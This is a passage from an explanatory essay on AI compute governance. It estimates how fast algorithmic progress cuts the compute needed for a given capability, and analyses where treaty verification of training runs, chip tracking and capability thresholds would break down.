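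Estimates also depend on which models researchers compare. By Epoch AI's rough figures, Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 within six months on about an eleventh of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall more than 120-fold in a year, twice the top of Barnett's range. But Moonshot, Kimi's developer, may simply be more efficient than OpenAI. If Moonshot also learned from other companies' models, part of the saving came from imitation, which reduces the compute needed to catch up with a leading model but not the compute needed to reach that level first.

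The price of running a model is falling too, and people can easily confuse the two rates. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This figure is not an estimate of g, because it tracks what users pay for answers, which can fall because of cheaper chips, smaller models or more efficient software. Distilling a large model into a small one, for example, makes answers cheaper, but somebody still has to train the large one first.

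### The speed-up of 2026

Progress in pretraining may recently have become much faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, presents measurements of how well the company's base models predict unseen data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

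This finding does not mean that g has risen sevenfold, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute or better data, and the trend line does not separate these causes. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of delayed research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is a one-off catch-up. The commenter treats this as the leading explanation but does not claim that it is definitely true. A few months of models from one company are too little evidence to decide the matter.

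Progress could still speed up. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to make them.

### From a data centre to a few servers

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls by the same factor every year. The time until it takes some smaller amount C is

t = ln(10²⁶ / C) / ln(g)

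For C = 10²³ FLOP, this is ln(1000) / ln(g). The table also gives the number of H100s that could complete each run in 100 days at 40% of peak speed.

| Compute needed | H100s for 100 days | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 10 | Years at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
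| 10²² FLOP | 3 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

The 100-day run becomes hard to find well before it fits on a few servers. Satellites can reliably detect sites of around 10,000 H100s, and the run would shrink to that size in about a year at g = 3, five and a half months at g = 10 and three months at g = 60.

The calculation leaves out a lot. For example, it assumes that g is constant, but AI systems that do research could raise it, and an agreement could lower it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) says that algorithmic progress might be much slower if developers couldn't keep increasing the scale of training, because some methods work only at new scales. A treaty that capped training would create that situation. Davidson adds that an earlier METR report, which foresaw no bottlenecks, is evidence against this possibility.

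Scale also limits how much a small developer can gain. If a method saves a lot of compute at 10²⁶ FLOP but little at 10²³, it won't help much in fitting the capability into the smaller run. The compute needed also can't keep falling at the same rate forever. At g = 10, the formula predicts that a training run would need only a single FLOP after 26 years, so progress must slow before then, though nobody knows when.

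A secret project would need the new methods as well as the chips. A small team can copy published methods, but if companies keep them secret, the team has to steal them or rediscover them through what may be many experiments.

The model also leaves out the copying of weights, which may matter more than anything else on this list. Open-weight models already trail closed ones by months, while even at g = 60 the compute needed to train a given capability takes 1.7 years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²³ FLOP. If that lag persisted, most people would be able to download the capability long before they could train it themselves on 29 chips. The fall in training compute matters most when an agreement has kept a model from being trained or its weights from spreading.

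### Where enforcement breaks first

Koopmanschap and Barten ask what happens to verification as a violation takes less computing. They define the "enforcement breaking point" of a policy as the compute threshold at which it stops working. Their starting principle is that any group of chips large enough to break the agreement must be under its control. This requires inspectors to solve three problems:

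- They have to stop owners from using monitored chips for banned work.
- They have to make sure that new chips go only to monitored sites.
- They have to find existing chips that somebody has hidden.

Watching known chips gets more expensive as the threshold falls, because more owners could break the rules. It remains possible, though, because inspectors monitor each chip individually and can have a site switched off as a last resort.

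Tracking new chips also remains fairly effective. Inspectors can follow each chip from the factory whatever the threshold is, although a thief needs to divert fewer chips when small clusters become dangerous. If the threshold falls far enough, a state might eventually be able to make adequate chips in a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the cluster it supplied, so searches for hidden clusters would fail before searches for secret factories did.

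That search gets harder because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

| Site | Power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

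The number of places to check also rises. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, compared with at most 1,325 above 10 MW. Millions of mid-size commercial customers draw about as much electricity as 100 H100s. Small sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer permits and sales records, so whistleblowers and document searches are less likely to expose them.

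It is unclear exactly how small a site must be to escape detection, because intelligence agencies may be able to find some small sites, and a state that deliberately hides its chips could conceal larger ones.

If inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. But any chips they miss become more dangerous as training takes less compute. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s can complete about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, far too little for a capability that takes 10²⁶. The cluster would be enough after about three years at g = 3, a year and a half at g = 10 or ten months at g = 60. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. They would have good reason to if old chips could later train dangerous models.

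Training spread over many small sites would make this problem worse, because each site could be too small to attract attention. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres.

### Forces in the other direction

Chip-making will probably stay concentrated for some years. Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect the supply chain to disperse soon, and Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. Governments can help keep chip-making concentrated by restricting exports of the equipment it requires. Inspectors would then have only a few factories to watch, even if a violation took very little compute.

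Monitoring hardware may also improve. A chip that securely recorded its computations would be as useful in a container as in a large data centre. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its FLOP, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

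Those times add up to between 5.5 and 8 years. Even at g = 3, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP after 5.5 years and 1.5 × 10²² FLOP after 8. The meters would therefore come too late to detect the first small training runs unless work on them started well before the agreement. Chips that companies had already sold would also lack them. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate secure processor that engineers could probably design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips, though inspectors would first have to find those chips.

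### The newest capability and any fixed capability

Frontier training compute is doubling every six months, or growing roughly fourfold a year. As long as this continues, developers of the most capable models will need very large sites, however efficient their methods become, because they will use the compute they save to build better models.

Suppose the best model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, frontier compute grows fourfold a year and g is 10. After three years, training the best model takes 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 1.9 million H100s running for 100 days. Matching the original model takes 29 H100s for the same period. Frontier training is still chemistry-like in scale, but reproducing the original model's capability has become biology-like.

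Whether a model's capability matters relative to other models or in absolute terms depends on the danger. If governments mainly fear that a rival will gain a military lead, they care about whose models are best, and inspectors could keep checking the largest training runs for as long as leading models need them. If they fear that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon, the lead is irrelevant. A pathogen does not become harder to make because better models exist, so a level of help that is dangerous today will still be dangerous when 29 chips are enough to train a model that can provide it.

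Cyberattacks are somewhere between the two. An old model may find fewer weaknesses once defenders use newer models to repair their software. But a hospital that never updates its computers would remain as vulnerable to the old model as it was when the model was released.

A strict cap on training stops the largest permitted run from growing, which removes one of the things that keep frontier training visible. Meanwhile, better methods continue to reduce the compute needed to reach a banned capability. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose therefore has to deal from the start with fixed capabilities that take less and less compute to train, whereas a treaty that only requires notice of the largest runs can raise its threshold as the frontier grows.

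### Lowering the threshold

Negotiators could respond by lowering the compute threshold as training methods improve. Barnett explains that they would have to lower both the amount of training allowed at monitored sites and the size of cluster that may operate without monitoring.

To keep a fixed capability out of reach, both limits would have to fall by about a factor of g every year. At g = 10, a ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to start at 10²² FLOP two years later. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that set numerical thresholds for a ban, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest and loosest thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, equivalent to 1.7 to 6.3 years of algorithmic progress.

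Each reduction in the threshold brings more universities and small companies under inspection. States may also be slow to agree to reductions. The CWC's members first added chemicals to its schedules in 2019, more than 20 years after the treaty took effect. An AI treaty could include a formula that lowers the threshold automatically, but negotiators would have to agree on g, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of 20.

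Regulators who want to cover only the newest models have the opposite problem, because a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary ones. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Raising a threshold can make sense for following the frontier, and lowering it can make sense for following a fixed capability, but a single threshold can't do both.

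### Restricting research

Governments could also try to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, ideally only on work that improves general capabilities. In the worked example, the compute needed for the capability falls to 10²³ FLOP in three years when g is 10. This would take a little over six years if g were reduced to 3, and 20 years if it were reduced to about 1.4.

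Research is much harder to inspect than training. Developing a better training method may take only a few people and small experiments, and the same work may be part of permitted research. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, but this could fail if they moved to a country that refused to cooperate. A state might also refuse access to a classified programme even if it was following the rules. The treaty's chemistry-like limit on training would therefore depend on a biology-like limit on research.

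Few people can advance the frontier, which helps verification for now. A government that recruited many of them for a secret project would risk someone noticing their absence. That advantage would largely disappear if AI systems could do the research. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question of how much research bans would slow the fall in compute requirements to future work.

### Rules based on capability

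A rule could instead apply to what a model can do. Pachocki proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that companies would each adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published the company's loss figures.

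A limit on loss adjusts automatically to some algorithmic progress. If a developer reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model still reaches the limit, whereas a compute threshold would miss it. But loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on it could treat GPT-4o and o3 as nearly equal despite the 22-point difference in their capability scores.

Lorica describes two ways companies might respond, both of which appear in Kaplan's post. They would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems. They could also spend a pause finding better training methods, in which case the next permitted run might produce a much larger jump.

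Inspectors would need more access to enforce a limit on loss than to count chips, because they would have to test the model on data that its developer had not used in training. They could test only the models they know about, so the limit would help when a developer at a monitored site needs less compute than expected, but it would not help them find a hidden cluster.

### Using the time to prepare

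If a fixed capability will eventually become cheap to train, governments can treat verification as a way to gain time. In the example, they would have between 1.7 and 6.3 years before 29 chips were enough to train a model with that capability. They would have less time if somebody released the weights, so gaining that time also depends on protecting the weights.

How useful the time is depends on the threat. For cyberattacks, developers could give software companies early access to a new model so they can fix the weaknesses it finds. Many fixes take days or weeks, though replacing old equipment in a hospital or power station can take years. Defences against biological weapons, such as vaccine factories and systems for detecting outbreaks, may take longer to build than the fastest estimates of g allow.

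Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states focus on managing behaviour when they cannot verify limits on a technology. Governments would watch for the effects of an attack and punish whoever was responsible, without having to inspect models or chips. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage is done. Such a delay may be tolerable for a bank theft but is a poor way to handle a pandemic.

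Governments may not know when to start preparing. Barnett finds no clear point of no return, since nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many. Barnett therefore recommends starting before there is agreement that AI needs restraining, by registering chips, developing monitoring equipment and opening talks between the United States and China. These steps cost relatively little if the danger turns out to be small, and chips are much easier to register before their owners have a reason to hide them.
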